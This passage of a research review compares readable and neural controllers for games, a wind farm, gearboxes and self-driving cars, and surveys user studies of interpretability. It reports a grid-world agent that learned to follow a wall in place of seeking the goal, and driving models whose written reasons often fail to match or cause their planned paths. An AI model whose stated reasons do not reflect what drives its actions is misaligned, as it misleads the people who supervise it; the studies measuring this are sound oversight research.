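| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three-dimensional grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 | 53.20 |

On most of these tasks, each tree did about as well as the network trained in a similar way. VIPER failed on the three-dimensional grid because its teacher had failed there. DTPO failed on the frozen lake, where a network trained by policy gradient did even worse. Much of the apparent difference between imitation and direct training therefore comes from the difference between two ways of learning from reward. SYMPOL's comparison avoids this problem because its distilled trees came from networks trained with the same algorithm.

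The pendulum is the exception. DTPO did far worse than VIPER there, although a network trained by policy gradient solved the task well. This contradicts the SYMPOL study, where SYMPOL beat distillation on the pendulum by a wide margin. The two versions of the task differ, since DTPO's pendulum allows only full force left or right, but a designer could not have predicted either result from the other.

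The frozen lake results qualify the argument about wasted leaves. With up to 16 leaves, VIPER's tree reached the goal almost as often as its teacher. It did badly with only eight leaves in the earlier study, though that study used a different teacher and scale. Imitation seems to fail when the tree is too small for the teacher's strategy, and a few more leaves can fix this. Vos and Verwer also found that the two methods performed about equally well with 128 leaves. The case for direct training is therefore strongest for the smallest trees, which are also the ones people can read.

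Direct training can also fail to find a good simple controller even when one exists, as the reward-only search did on the harder racing track. An engineer can run both methods and keep the controller with the higher return.

### An agent that followed the wall

Returns alone would not have revealed a problem with one of SYMPOL's grid-world controllers. In DistShift, the agent starts in a room with strips of lava and must reach a goal in the top right corner. The goal and the lava were in the same places in every training episode. SYMPOL's tree solved the task consistently, with a return of 0.939.

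Marton and colleagues then read the tree, which checks what is on particular squares next to the agent. These checks amount to two rules: keep an empty square on the left, and don't step into lava. Following the first rule takes the agent along the wall, which in this room leads to the goal. The tree has no rule for finding the goal or for getting around lava that blocks the way.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent learns real skills in training but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, and the two goals coincide in the training environment. To confirm this interpretation, Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions from the start, and it solved the randomised rooms. The new tree avoids lava and walls, recognises the goal when it is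 nearby and walks into it.

The researchers knew what to test from reading the tree, and the test confirmed their reading. The neural networks failed in the same way when the goal moved, but nobody could have seen this by inspecting their weights.

This is a favourable example, though. The designers of DistShift built it to expose this kind of failure, so Marton and colleagues had a good idea what to look for, and the agent sees only a few squares. The repair came from changing the training environment, which designers can also do for a network. The tree helped by showing that the change was necessary.

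Marton and colleagues add that distilled trees would be less suitable for such an inspection because, given the loss in conversion, a reader can't be sure of interpreting the real policy. That is true of a tree that only explains the network, but a distilled tree that replaces the network is itself the real policy. In DistShift, the distilled trees earned slightly more reward than SYMPOL's. If one of them had also learned to follow the wall, a reader could have seen this from its tests in the same way.

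## Tests on real operating data: wind farms, engines and driving

The trees and programs described so far played games or controlled simulated robots, in environments whose designers wrote every rule. Engineers who run industrial equipment must deal with wrong forecasts, markets that react to their actions, and standards that limit what software they may install. A study of a Belgian wind farm uses operating records to compare readable and unreadable controllers, and gives the cost of each in euros.

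### Balancing the grid with a wind farm

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. A Belgian wind farm sells its expected output a day ahead, and the grid operator, Elia, then charges or pays the farm for any difference between what it sold and what it delivers. Elia settles these differences every 15 minutes at an imbalance price, which is usually negative when the grid has too much power and positive when it has too little.

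A farm can profit by deliberately departing from its schedule. If the price is −€200 per megawatt-hour and the farm keeps its turbines 40 MW below schedule for the whole 15 minutes, it delivers 10 megawatt-hours less than it sold, and Elia pays it €2,000. If the price ends up at +€100, the farm owes €1,000 instead. The farm learns the final price only when the 15 minutes are over, and Elia's running estimates arrive two minutes late. A large farm can also cause its own loss, because turning down too far may change the grid's surplus into a shortage and make the price positive.

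Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, built controllers for Norther, a 370 MW offshore farm. Every minute, the controller receives five numbers:

- the latest estimate of the imbalance price
- a forecast of the whole grid's surplus or shortage
- how much more or less energy than scheduled the farm has delivered in this period
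- the estimated error in the farm's own power forecast
- the minute of the period, from 0 to 14

It returns how far, in megawatts, the farm should depart from its schedule. The teacher is a neural network with two layers of 256 units, like the mountain-car network. It learned through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, over 200,000 simulated 15-minute episodes. Bruninx and colleagues trained all the controllers on data from January 2022 to June 2023 and tested them on data from July to December 2023.

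The student is an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with effects for single inputs and for pairs of inputs:

action = β₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*zᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)

Here β₀ is a constant and each *z* is one of the five inputs. Each *fᵢ* is a curve that shows what one input adds to the action, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map that shows what a pair of inputs adds. To calculate an action, a reader looks up the current values on every plot and adds the results. In one example, the model cuts output by 35.2 MW. The biggest contribution comes from a price between −€150 and −€200. The forecast contributes in the opposite direction because it shows only a moderate surplus, and several smaller effects make up the rest.

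The full model has five curves and ten heat maps. Besides transparency, Bruninx and colleagues wanted a market expert to be able to justify every effect to Elia and the farm's operator, and one curve failed this test. The less energy the farm had delivered so far in the period, the further the model turned it down. That makes sense if the farm is short because the controller has been holding back power and will keep doing so. But if the farm is short because the wind was weaker than forecast, the controller would cut output because of the weather, regardless of what the grid needed. Bruninx and colleagues replaced the curve with a heat map that also takes the forecast error into account. Their final, expert-based model has one curve, for the price, and six heat maps.

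### What transparency cost

The costs below are averages over the test period, in euros per megawatt of capacity per 15 minutes. R² measures how closely a student's actions follow the network's. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means the student does no better than always guessing the network's average action.

| Controller | Mean cost | Saving against no control | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
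| No control | 3.22 | – | – |
| Price-threshold rule | 1.47 | 54% | – |
| Decision tree, depth 2 | 1.21 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% | 0.45 |
| Expert-based additive model | 0.63 | 80% | 0.57 |
| Expert-based additive model with value weighting | 0.58 | 82% | 0.57 |
| Full additive model | 0.36 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93% | – |

The price-threshold rule is common in the industry. Under this rule, a wind farm cuts output to the minimum when the estimated price is below −€186, produces as much as the wind allows when the price is above €230, and otherwise keeps to the schedule.

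Replacing the network with the full additive model raises the mean cost by 0.15. Keeping only the effects that experts can justify raises it by another 0.27, nearly twice as much, and value weighting lowers it by 0.05. For a 370 MW farm over six months, the additive form adds about €1.0 million, the experts' restrictions add €1.8 million, and the weighting saves €0.3 million.

An owner who is free to install the network would lose about €2.4 million in half a year by choosing the final readable model instead. An owner who would never install a network and now uses the price-threshold rule would gain about €5.8 million by switching to the readable model. The readable model also limits extreme costs about as well as the network does. The most expensive 15 minutes of the test cost €193 per megawatt with the readable model and €196 with the network.

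The expert-based model has seven effects instead of fifteen, so part of its extra cost may come from its smaller size rather than from the demand for justification. Bruninx and colleagues did not try value weighting on the full model, which might have brought it even closer to the network. The seven plots are also harder to read than they sound. The price appears in four of them, so someone who wants to know how a falling price affects the farm has to combine a curve with three heat maps.

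### A poor copy that controls well

An R² of 0.57 is low. On average, the expert-based model's action differs from the network's by 19% of the farm's capacity, or about 70 MW. Even LightGBM, an unreadable method that fits many decision trees, reached only 0.72. Yet the weighted expert model keeps 88% of the network's savings, and the full additive model 95%.

One likely reason is that many of the disagreements cost almost nothing, for example a difference of 70 MW when the final price is close to zero. Soft actor-critic also rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, and no student can copy that randomness.

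Value weighting is an attempt to concentrate the student on the expensive cases. Ordinary distillation minimises the average squared difference between the teacher's action *a* and the student's action *â*. Bruninx and colleagues multiply each difference by a weight:

loss = average of ω(*g*) × (*a* − *â*)²

In the expert-based version, *g* is the network's profit in that period minus the profit from the price-threshold rule. The method caps extreme values of *g*, rescales the rest to between −1 and 1, and applies an exponential function so that every weight is positive. VIPER weights a state by how much the worst action there would lose. The wind farm's weights depend instead on how well the teacher network actually did, so periods in which it earned less than the simple rule count for less when the student is trained to copy it.

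The weighting reduced the mean cost by 8% but left R² at 0.57, so comparing the two students by fidelity alone would have shown no difference between them. Students with higher R² generally saved more here, but fidelity gives little idea of how much money a student will save.

The model's price curve also dips sharply between −€150 and −€200 and then recovers, although one would expect the farm to cut output more as the price falls. The neural network behaves the same way. Bruninx and colleagues checked the data and found that the final price is more likely to be negative when the estimate lies in this range. They suspect that competitors with threshold rules react only to even lower prices, so the market has not yet overreacted. If they are right, the dip will become a mistake when competitors change their thresholds, and an engineer who has seen the plot will know which part of the controller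 to watch.

Bruninx and colleagues tested the controllers only in a simulator. It used measurements from the real farm and Elia's actual price formula, so the simulated price responds to the farm's own actions. But historical records cannot show how other traders would respond to a 370 MW farm that behaves differently. Bruninx and colleagues say companies rarely deploy learned controllers because they are unreadable. An operator's decision to install the readable one would test that explanation.

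### A gear-shifting table for engineers

Carmakers have a more formal reason to avoid neural networks. ISO 26262, the international standard for automotive software, does not cover machine learning, so engineers still control engines and gearboxes with look-up tables that they tune by hand. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025), a study by Bosch Engineering and several research institutes, produces such a table from a trained network. The researchers tested the table only in simulation, on standard driving cycles meant to resemble real traffic, so their evidence is further from operating data than the wind farm's.

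The task is to choose a gear from the vehicle's speed, the engine's speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Laflamme and colleagues first tried to learn the table directly from the reward. This took too much experience, because every entry has to be learned separately, and someone has to decide in advance where to divide each input. They therefore trained networks to save fuel while following a prescribed speed, evaluated each network at 100 values of each input, and fitted a decision tree of limited depth to the outputs.

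The last step turns the tree into a table. The thresholds in the tree split each input into ranges, one more than the number of thresholds for that input. Multiplying the number of ranges for each input gives the number of table entries. A tree of depth 3 had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

On the cycle used for training, the results were:

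| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's standard gear-shifting logic | 38.76 | 8 |
| Table with 30 entries | 40.88 | 0 |
| Neural network | 46.50 | 8 |

A speed fault means the car strayed outside the permitted speed range for more than a second, and the test allows ten such faults. The table used about 5% less fuel per mile than the standard logic and followed the prescribed speed better, but it kept only about a quarter of the network's improvement in fuel economy. It is also a favourable case, because Laflamme and colleagues distilled 34 networks and picked the smallest tree that beat the standard logic.

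Trees matched their networks reliably only at a depth of about nine. On driving cycles they had not trained on, trees of depth 6 did about as well as the networks, while trees of depth 3 were less economical and more erratic. But a table grows much faster than the tree it is made from. A full tree of depth 6 has 63 tests. If these used 21 different thresholds for each of the three inputs, the table would have 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 entries, too many for anyone to check one by one.

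The table has only 30 entries, so engineers who know gearboxes can easily spot problems before the software reaches a car. One entry selects fifth gear when the car is moving fast, the engine is running fast and the driver is pressing the pedal lightly, although the neighbouring entries select eighth. In the simulation, the car briefly dropped to fifth gear where both the network and the standard logic stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues point out that engineers could change this entry to 8 and test the result, but do not report doing so themselves. The table also never selects first or seventh gear, and it shifts often because the reward did not include comfort or wear.

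### A readable layer inside a driving planner

A gearbox has three numerical inputs, while a self-driving car has to interpret camera images. Many developers split the job into modules. A perception module lists the cars, cyclists and lanes around the vehicle, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers along it. Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, recommend using readable rules for decisions such as lane changes and leaving perception to neural networks, but they report no measurements. An end-to-end network goes from images to a path without listing what is around the vehicle, so its designers have to find something else to inspect.

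In an early proposal from 2020, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues made the part that steers very small and modelled its wiring on a roundworm's nervous system. This design, called a neural circuit policy, kept a car in its lane with 19 artificial neurons and 253 connections, and researchers could plot what each neuron did as the road curved. But the neurons received 32 features that an ordinary image network had computed from the camera, and nobody had assigned these features a meaning.

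Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added a readable step to a planner that already worked. The planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving. It receives the perception module's list of objects, generates several candidate paths, and scores each one. Kenny and colleagues replaced the network's final scoring layer with two new layers. The first rates how well the scene fits concepts such as "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second computes the path's score from those ratings alone. The researchers trained the new layers to recognise labelled scenes and to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

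On a large driving benchmark, the altered planner's results differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure. But it named scenes poorly, with an average precision of 23%, so most of the concepts it reported did not apply. This weakens the claim that the explanations are faithful. The planner's path does depend on the number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but that number is often high when there is no stopped vehicle, so it may also carry other information that the planner uses.

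Kenny and colleagues then tested this planner in a real car on closed courses, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped there.

In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" rating stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to approach more slowly. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the rider. Separate rule-based safety software had stopped the car each time. The readable layer had correctly warned the driver of a problem that was not visible in the car's behaviour.

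In an online follow-up with 120 people, those who saw the planner's concepts agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guesses (average rating 3.37) than those who saw a generic message (5.46). The researchers chose situations in which the explanations had proved useful, so the difference doesn't show how often such explanations help on an ordinary drive.

### Cars that write down their reasons

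Since 2025, much of the research on explaining driving has moved to vision-language-action models. These are large networks that take in camera images and text, write a short account of what the car should do and why, and then output a path. One of the best known, introduced in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), writes a sentence such as "slow down for the red traffic light" and then plans about six seconds of movement. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation.

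The models have grown since then. Yalçın reports in *Kendi kendine düşünen araçlar geliyor* that Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessors, and that in a demonstration a Mercedes announced it was slowing down for a pedestrian. Models of this size are hard to fit into a car. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes them as teacher models that developers distil into smaller ones, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers the models that must run on the vehicle's own computer. Distillation makes the network faster but not readable, so a supervisor would still depend on its written reasons. Each distilled model would also need its own tests, because its path may depend on those reasons more or less than the teacher's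 path does.

Alpamayo writes its reasons before it generates a path, but those reasons may not affect the path. The part that generates the path also has access to the images and the car's recent motion, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, so it could generate the path without using the text at all. *Alpamayo-R1*'s better results don't show whether the text affects the path, because learning to write reasons may improve the whole network even if a particular sentence has no influence on a particular steering decision.

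### Changing the reasons to see if the car turns

In an early test, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while removing navigation instructions and data on the car's motion reduced them sharply. The comparison measures what training on written reasons contributes, but not whether a finished model acts on the reasons it writes.

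Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested finished models directly. They left the camera images alone, changed the model's written reasoning, and measured how far the planned path moved. To allow for models that react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. These are the average shifts for three models on 349 real driving events:

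| Model | Reasoning deleted | Reasoning rewritten to give a different decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA reacts more to missing text than to text with a different meaning, while Alpamayo-1.5 does the opposite. Alpamayo-1.5 plans almost exactly the same path without the sentence, but a false sentence shifts the path off course. On a separate set of scenes, rewriting the reasoning of a fourth model, ORION, had no more effect than paraphrasing it. ORION's path generator receives only an internal summary, not the sentence itself.

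Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, since even the strongest change to the reasoning's meaning moved the path less than a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That is a severe standard, because a car without cameras has lost nearly all the information it needs. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewritten sentence still moved the end of the path by about two metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

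Two other experiments gave conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5. *VLADriveBench* (2026) finds that the model's reasoning affects its actions, and that ORION's does not. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, swapped in contradictory reasons and found that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, but they did this for only one scene. The larger experiments are stronger evidence, and they suggest that whether the reasons influence the driving depends on the model.

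In its main experiment, *CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Models that answered well did not plan more accurate paths, but with only 13 models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation between answer accuracy and path accuracy.

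### Reasons that match the path without causing it

A sentence can describe a path correctly without influencing it. Manalu and colleagues collected cases in which a model had announced a move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. On the same driving events, AutoVLA's path matched its announcement in 66 of 74 cases, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. Yet changing the meaning of AutoVLA's reasoning has little effect on its path, whereas Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond when someone rewrites the sentence. Perhaps AutoVLA's sentence and path both follow from the navigation instruction. *VLADriveBench* reports the same mismatch between agreement and influence, with close agreement in ORION and poor agreement in Alpamayo-1.5. A supervisor who judged the models by how well their words fit their driving would therefore be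 wrong about which model's reasoning affects its path.

The coin-toss figure probably makes Alpamayo look worse than it is. A car that moves half a metre to the left within its lane will still end up to the right of where it was heading if the road bends right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem by having people judge 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's outputs in their road context. They first rejected 50 of the written reasons, mostly for mentioning things that the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. Of the remaining 100 reasons, 74 matched the planned path.

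Developers have begun to train models so that their reasoning and actions agree more closely. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved this consistency by 37%, and the quality of the reasoning by 45% as graded by another AI model. However, Yu and colleagues cite work by Foutter and colleagues in which people judged that such training often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a training method that adds a separate reward for faithful reasoning, so that a model can't get the full reward just by driving well.

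Even when a model's stated reasons are unreliable, a contradiction between the text and the planned path may signal danger. Among the 100 cases with acceptable reasons in the study by Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. They built a program that compares the text and path while the car drives, and it worked better when they gave it the path's position relative to the lanes as well as the raw coordinates. It caught most of the unsafe contradictions but also raised many false alarms. A program of this kind can't catch an unsafe path that matches the text, as the two unsafe matching paths did.

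## User experiments: can people follow and check the simple version?

The researchers who found faults by reading a controller had usually built it themselves. Kohler and colleagues knew that their Pong program should follow the ball, and Bruninx and colleagues knew roughly what a price curve should look like. Supervisors, inspectors and accident investigators often know less, so it matters whether other people can understand a controller its designers call readable.

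Understanding a controller involves at least three abilities. The first is predicting what the controller will do in a given situation, such as which way the mountain car will push. The second is checking whether a rule meets a requirement in every situation, such as whether the car always reaches the hilltop. The third is noticing a fault that nobody has pointed out, such as a Pong program steering by the wrong paddle. Lipton's simulatability covers only prediction, and people who can predict a model well may still be bad at checking it or noticing its faults.

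### Checking whether a rule guarantees a win

Engineers sometimes state what a robot must do in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that have to hold at certain times. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (the subtitle is "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), looked for evidence that people understand such specifications. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called them interpretable, and none of the 25 had tested this on anyone except the authors. One specification that they quote from this literature reads:

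- φ = (φ₁ and φ₂) or (not φ₁ and φ₃)
- φ₁ = G[470, 491] (*z* < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473, 490] (*v* ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473, 491] (*y* < 10.54)

Here *y* and *z* are coordinates and *v* is the speed in the *y* direction. G means a condition holds throughout the period in brackets, and F means it holds at some moment in that period. In plain words, if *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then the speed must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. If *z* does not stay below 1.69, then *y* must be below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491.

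Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by bringing a flag home without running into any of the red robots, which never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plans could meet it and still lose, or no plan could meet it.

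Checking what a specification allows is harder than translating its symbols. Suppose a specification requires a blue robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and never enter a red robot's square. A robot that reaches the flag and stays there meets the specification, but blue has not won, even though the specification sounds like a description of winning.

Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged 50%. Participants tended to approve, so they were mostly right about the specifications that guaranteed a win and mostly wrong about the ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they had found one winning plan.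 Wrongly approving a specification is the more dangerous mistake in an inspection, because the approved rule permits the failure.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some in English with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The paper doesn't give separate scores for each format.

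Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, where 1 would mean that the more familiar person always scored higher. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right. This group is too small to show how well experts can do, and probably few of them had practised this particular task.

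People seem to do better when they only have to compare a formula with a single run of the system. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants did this task and were right more often. But those participants were students and researchers who already knew temporal logic, and they chose between two answers instead of three.

The capture-the-flag question was whether any permitted case loses. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to answer the same kind of question about a small Pong tree in under five seconds. A simple form may therefore help with checking mainly because it lets a computer do the checking. Someone still has to write the formula for what counts as losing, and people can get that wrong too.

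### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

People did much better at applying short rules to one case at a time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules by hand about the food and medicine that imaginary aliens need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule was:

calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains

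If the alien is calm, or is nodding on a sunny day, the system recommends either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants had to choose a recommendation that followed from the rules, judge whether a given recommendation followed from them, or judge whether changing one observation about the alien would change the answer.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments online and varied the rules in three ways:

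| Change to the rules | Effect on the time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| More new concepts (from one to five) | About 20 seconds longer |
| More rules, or longer ones | About 10 seconds longer |
| The same condition appears in more rules | A few seconds at most, and not statistically significant |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that comes up repeatedly. The rules can name and define it once, or spell it out each time. Lage and colleagues expected names to save time, as programmers usually do, but participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts. They may have lost time going back and forth between a rule and its definitions.

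This matters for controllers written as programs, because programmers often define an intermediate quantity, such as a target speed, and use it in several places. Counting leaves or bytes would not show that a new concept is harder for the reader than a repeated variable. However, each question involved a different alien, and participants had to use every concept to reach the answer. An engineer who works with the same target speed every day would probably stop having to think about its definition.

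None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably showed up as extra time. They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of those may have been rushing to collect their payment, but the results still come from people who had already shown they could do the task.

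People generally took longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to choose a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong. This complicates Weld's test of intelligibility, which is whether people can predict the effect of such a change. The test is easier than simulation for a long linear formula, but it was harder for these rule sets because changing an observation always made a different rule apply, so people had to work through the rules twice.

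### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see inside a model are better at noticing its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a linear formula that used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

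For each apartment, all the versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference between those four groups came from what people saw. Participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the two-input formula with its weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the two inflated prices than people who didn't see them. A second experiment with lower prices gave nearly the same results. The group that saw all eight weights was worst at guessing the model's predictions, so a transparent model can be harder to predict than a hidden one if it has too many parts.

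Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments, and two more experiments support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared among participants who saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual, but remained among those who saw no message.

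The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* adds another possible explanation. People who could predict the model well had already written down a high price for the unusual apartments, and they may have stuck too closely to it. If so, predicting the model well would make people worse at detecting its faults. This can't be the full explanation, because in the last experiment nobody had to guess the model's prediction first, and people who saw the weights without a warning still did worse.

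The model's mistake in these experiments came from an odd combination of inputs, three bathrooms in a small apartment, which every group could see without knowing the model's weights. The fault in the Pong program, by contrast, was in the rule itself. The apartment experiments show that seeing a model's formula can distract people from an unusual case, but they don't show that hiding the formula helps people find faults in it. The remedies also work for models that nobody can read. Control-room software can ask operators for their own judgement before it displays the system's output, or it can flag unusual sensor readings.

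### A tree whose inputs have no names

The inputs to a distilled controller may mean nothing to a reader, unlike an apartment's floor area or number of bathrooms. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree, which earned almost exactly the same return as the network. They gave 50 people the tree and the input values for four game states, and asked them to work out the tree's action in each.

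The inputs are 16 numbers that another neural network computes from the screen. In one example, the reader reaches a decision like this:

1. F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. F7 is 0.00, which is below 1.97, so go left.
3. F11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so go left and take action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow these steps, but the steps don't show whether a ghost is nearby. When Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain the decision in ordinary English, it could produce little more than a statement that F13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. Someone could answer all four questions correctly and still not be able to tell whether an action was sensible or fatal.

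The experiment is also weak evidence about prediction. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, but they present the answers and response times only in charts and tested no other kind of policy for comparison. The four questions also don't seem to fit the printed tree. The tree starts with a test on F13, whereas the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to three levels to make them legible, but the returns they report come from the full trees.

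In the same paper, Qian and colleagues distilled a tree for the lunar lander that first tests the lander's vertical speed. A reader can see that the tree fires the main engine when the lander is falling, and can judge whether that makes sense. Testing people on both trees would show how much a tree's readability depends on its inputs, but the study used only Ms. Pac-Man.

### Laypeople who taught a car to race

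In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), users helped write the controller. Thirty-four people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught a simulated racing car by driving it with a gamepad. Half of them trained an ordinary neural network on their driving. The other 17 could also type instructions such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turned the instructions into a small program with named quantities, and a learning algorithm set the program's numbers to match the user's driving. These users also read an English summary of the car's strategy.

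Both groups could test their cars on the training track as often as they liked, and they stopped at similar average speeds there, 51.5 for the programs and 49.6 for the networks. The programs needed a little over half as much driving data as the networks. On ten tracks new to the users, the programs were about 8 points faster, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 14 points. They also did better from awkward starting positions and when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

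The users did not clearly recognise this advantage. When asked how well their car would drive on unseen tracks, those who had trained a program gave an average rating of 4.5, compared with 3.9 for the networks, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). On the training track, they rated the programs significantly higher, although measured performance was nearly the same.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that users could not identify what made the programs work on other tracks. That may be true, but ratings within each group varied by about 2 points, so an experiment with 17 people per group could easily miss a difference of half a point or even a full point. Each user also trained only one kind of controller and had nothing to compare it with.

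Some users understood the program well enough to change it. According to one summary, the car aimed for a speed of 25 when a quantity called *border* was 1, meaning a sharp corner was close, and 85 when no corner was near. The user then told the car to accelerate to maximum speed whenever *border* was below 0.4, and the next program contained that test. This is a good example of a layperson editing a controller, but it depended on the language model translating accurately in both directions. The model wrote the summary before the code, and the summary left out most of the numbers that the program later learned, so a user who relied on it could miss a fault in the code or in those numbers.

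The better driving also came partly from people's knowledge of the task, not from simplicity alone. Programs that the language model wrote without user instructions did worse, as did networks that received only the quantities the instructions mentioned. People's knowledge helped make the simple controller robust, as the human-written sketch did for Verma and colleagues' racing programs.

### Learning what a robot will do from examples

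Supervisors can also learn to predict a robot by watching it, without reading any rules. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses a method from mathematics teaching, in which pupils find and correct the error in a wrong solution. Participants watched a robot move around a grid and had to infer what it was trading off. In one task, a taxi robot delivered a package and lost points for every step and for driving through mud. The mud appeared as plain yellow squares so that participants could not guess the penalty from its appearance.

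After the demonstrations, a control group of 14 predicted the robot's path on new grids. A second group of 13 made the same predictions and explained them. The remaining 12 saw a wrong path, explained the error and gave the correct path. Narayan based the wrong paths on common mistakes by participants in earlier studies. Everyone received feedback and then took a test, and 30 of the 39 returned a day or so later for a second test.

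On both tests, the groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct paths or in the reward that wrong paths would have lost. Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations improved slightly on average and the control group got slightly worse. Narayan describes this in the abstract as better retention, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59 for correct paths). Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

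Participants' written explanations suggest why some predicted better than others. Those who reasoned mostly about costs, for example that a detour to a recharging station used more energy than it gained, generally did better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the robot's task. This is weak evidence at best, because most of the other categories of explanation contained only a few people. The experiment also did not test whether people could detect faults, because participants who saw a wrong path knew it was wrong.

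### What the experiments leave uncompared

The six experiments cover different combinations of ability and arrangement:

| Experiment | Ability | Arrangement it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Checking a rule | A simple rule that directly limits what the robot does |
| Lage and colleagues | Predicting an output | Any of the three, since people saw only the rules |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Predicting an output and detecting a fault | A directly trained simple model, visible or hidden |
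| Qian and colleagues | Predicting an action | A distilled replacement |
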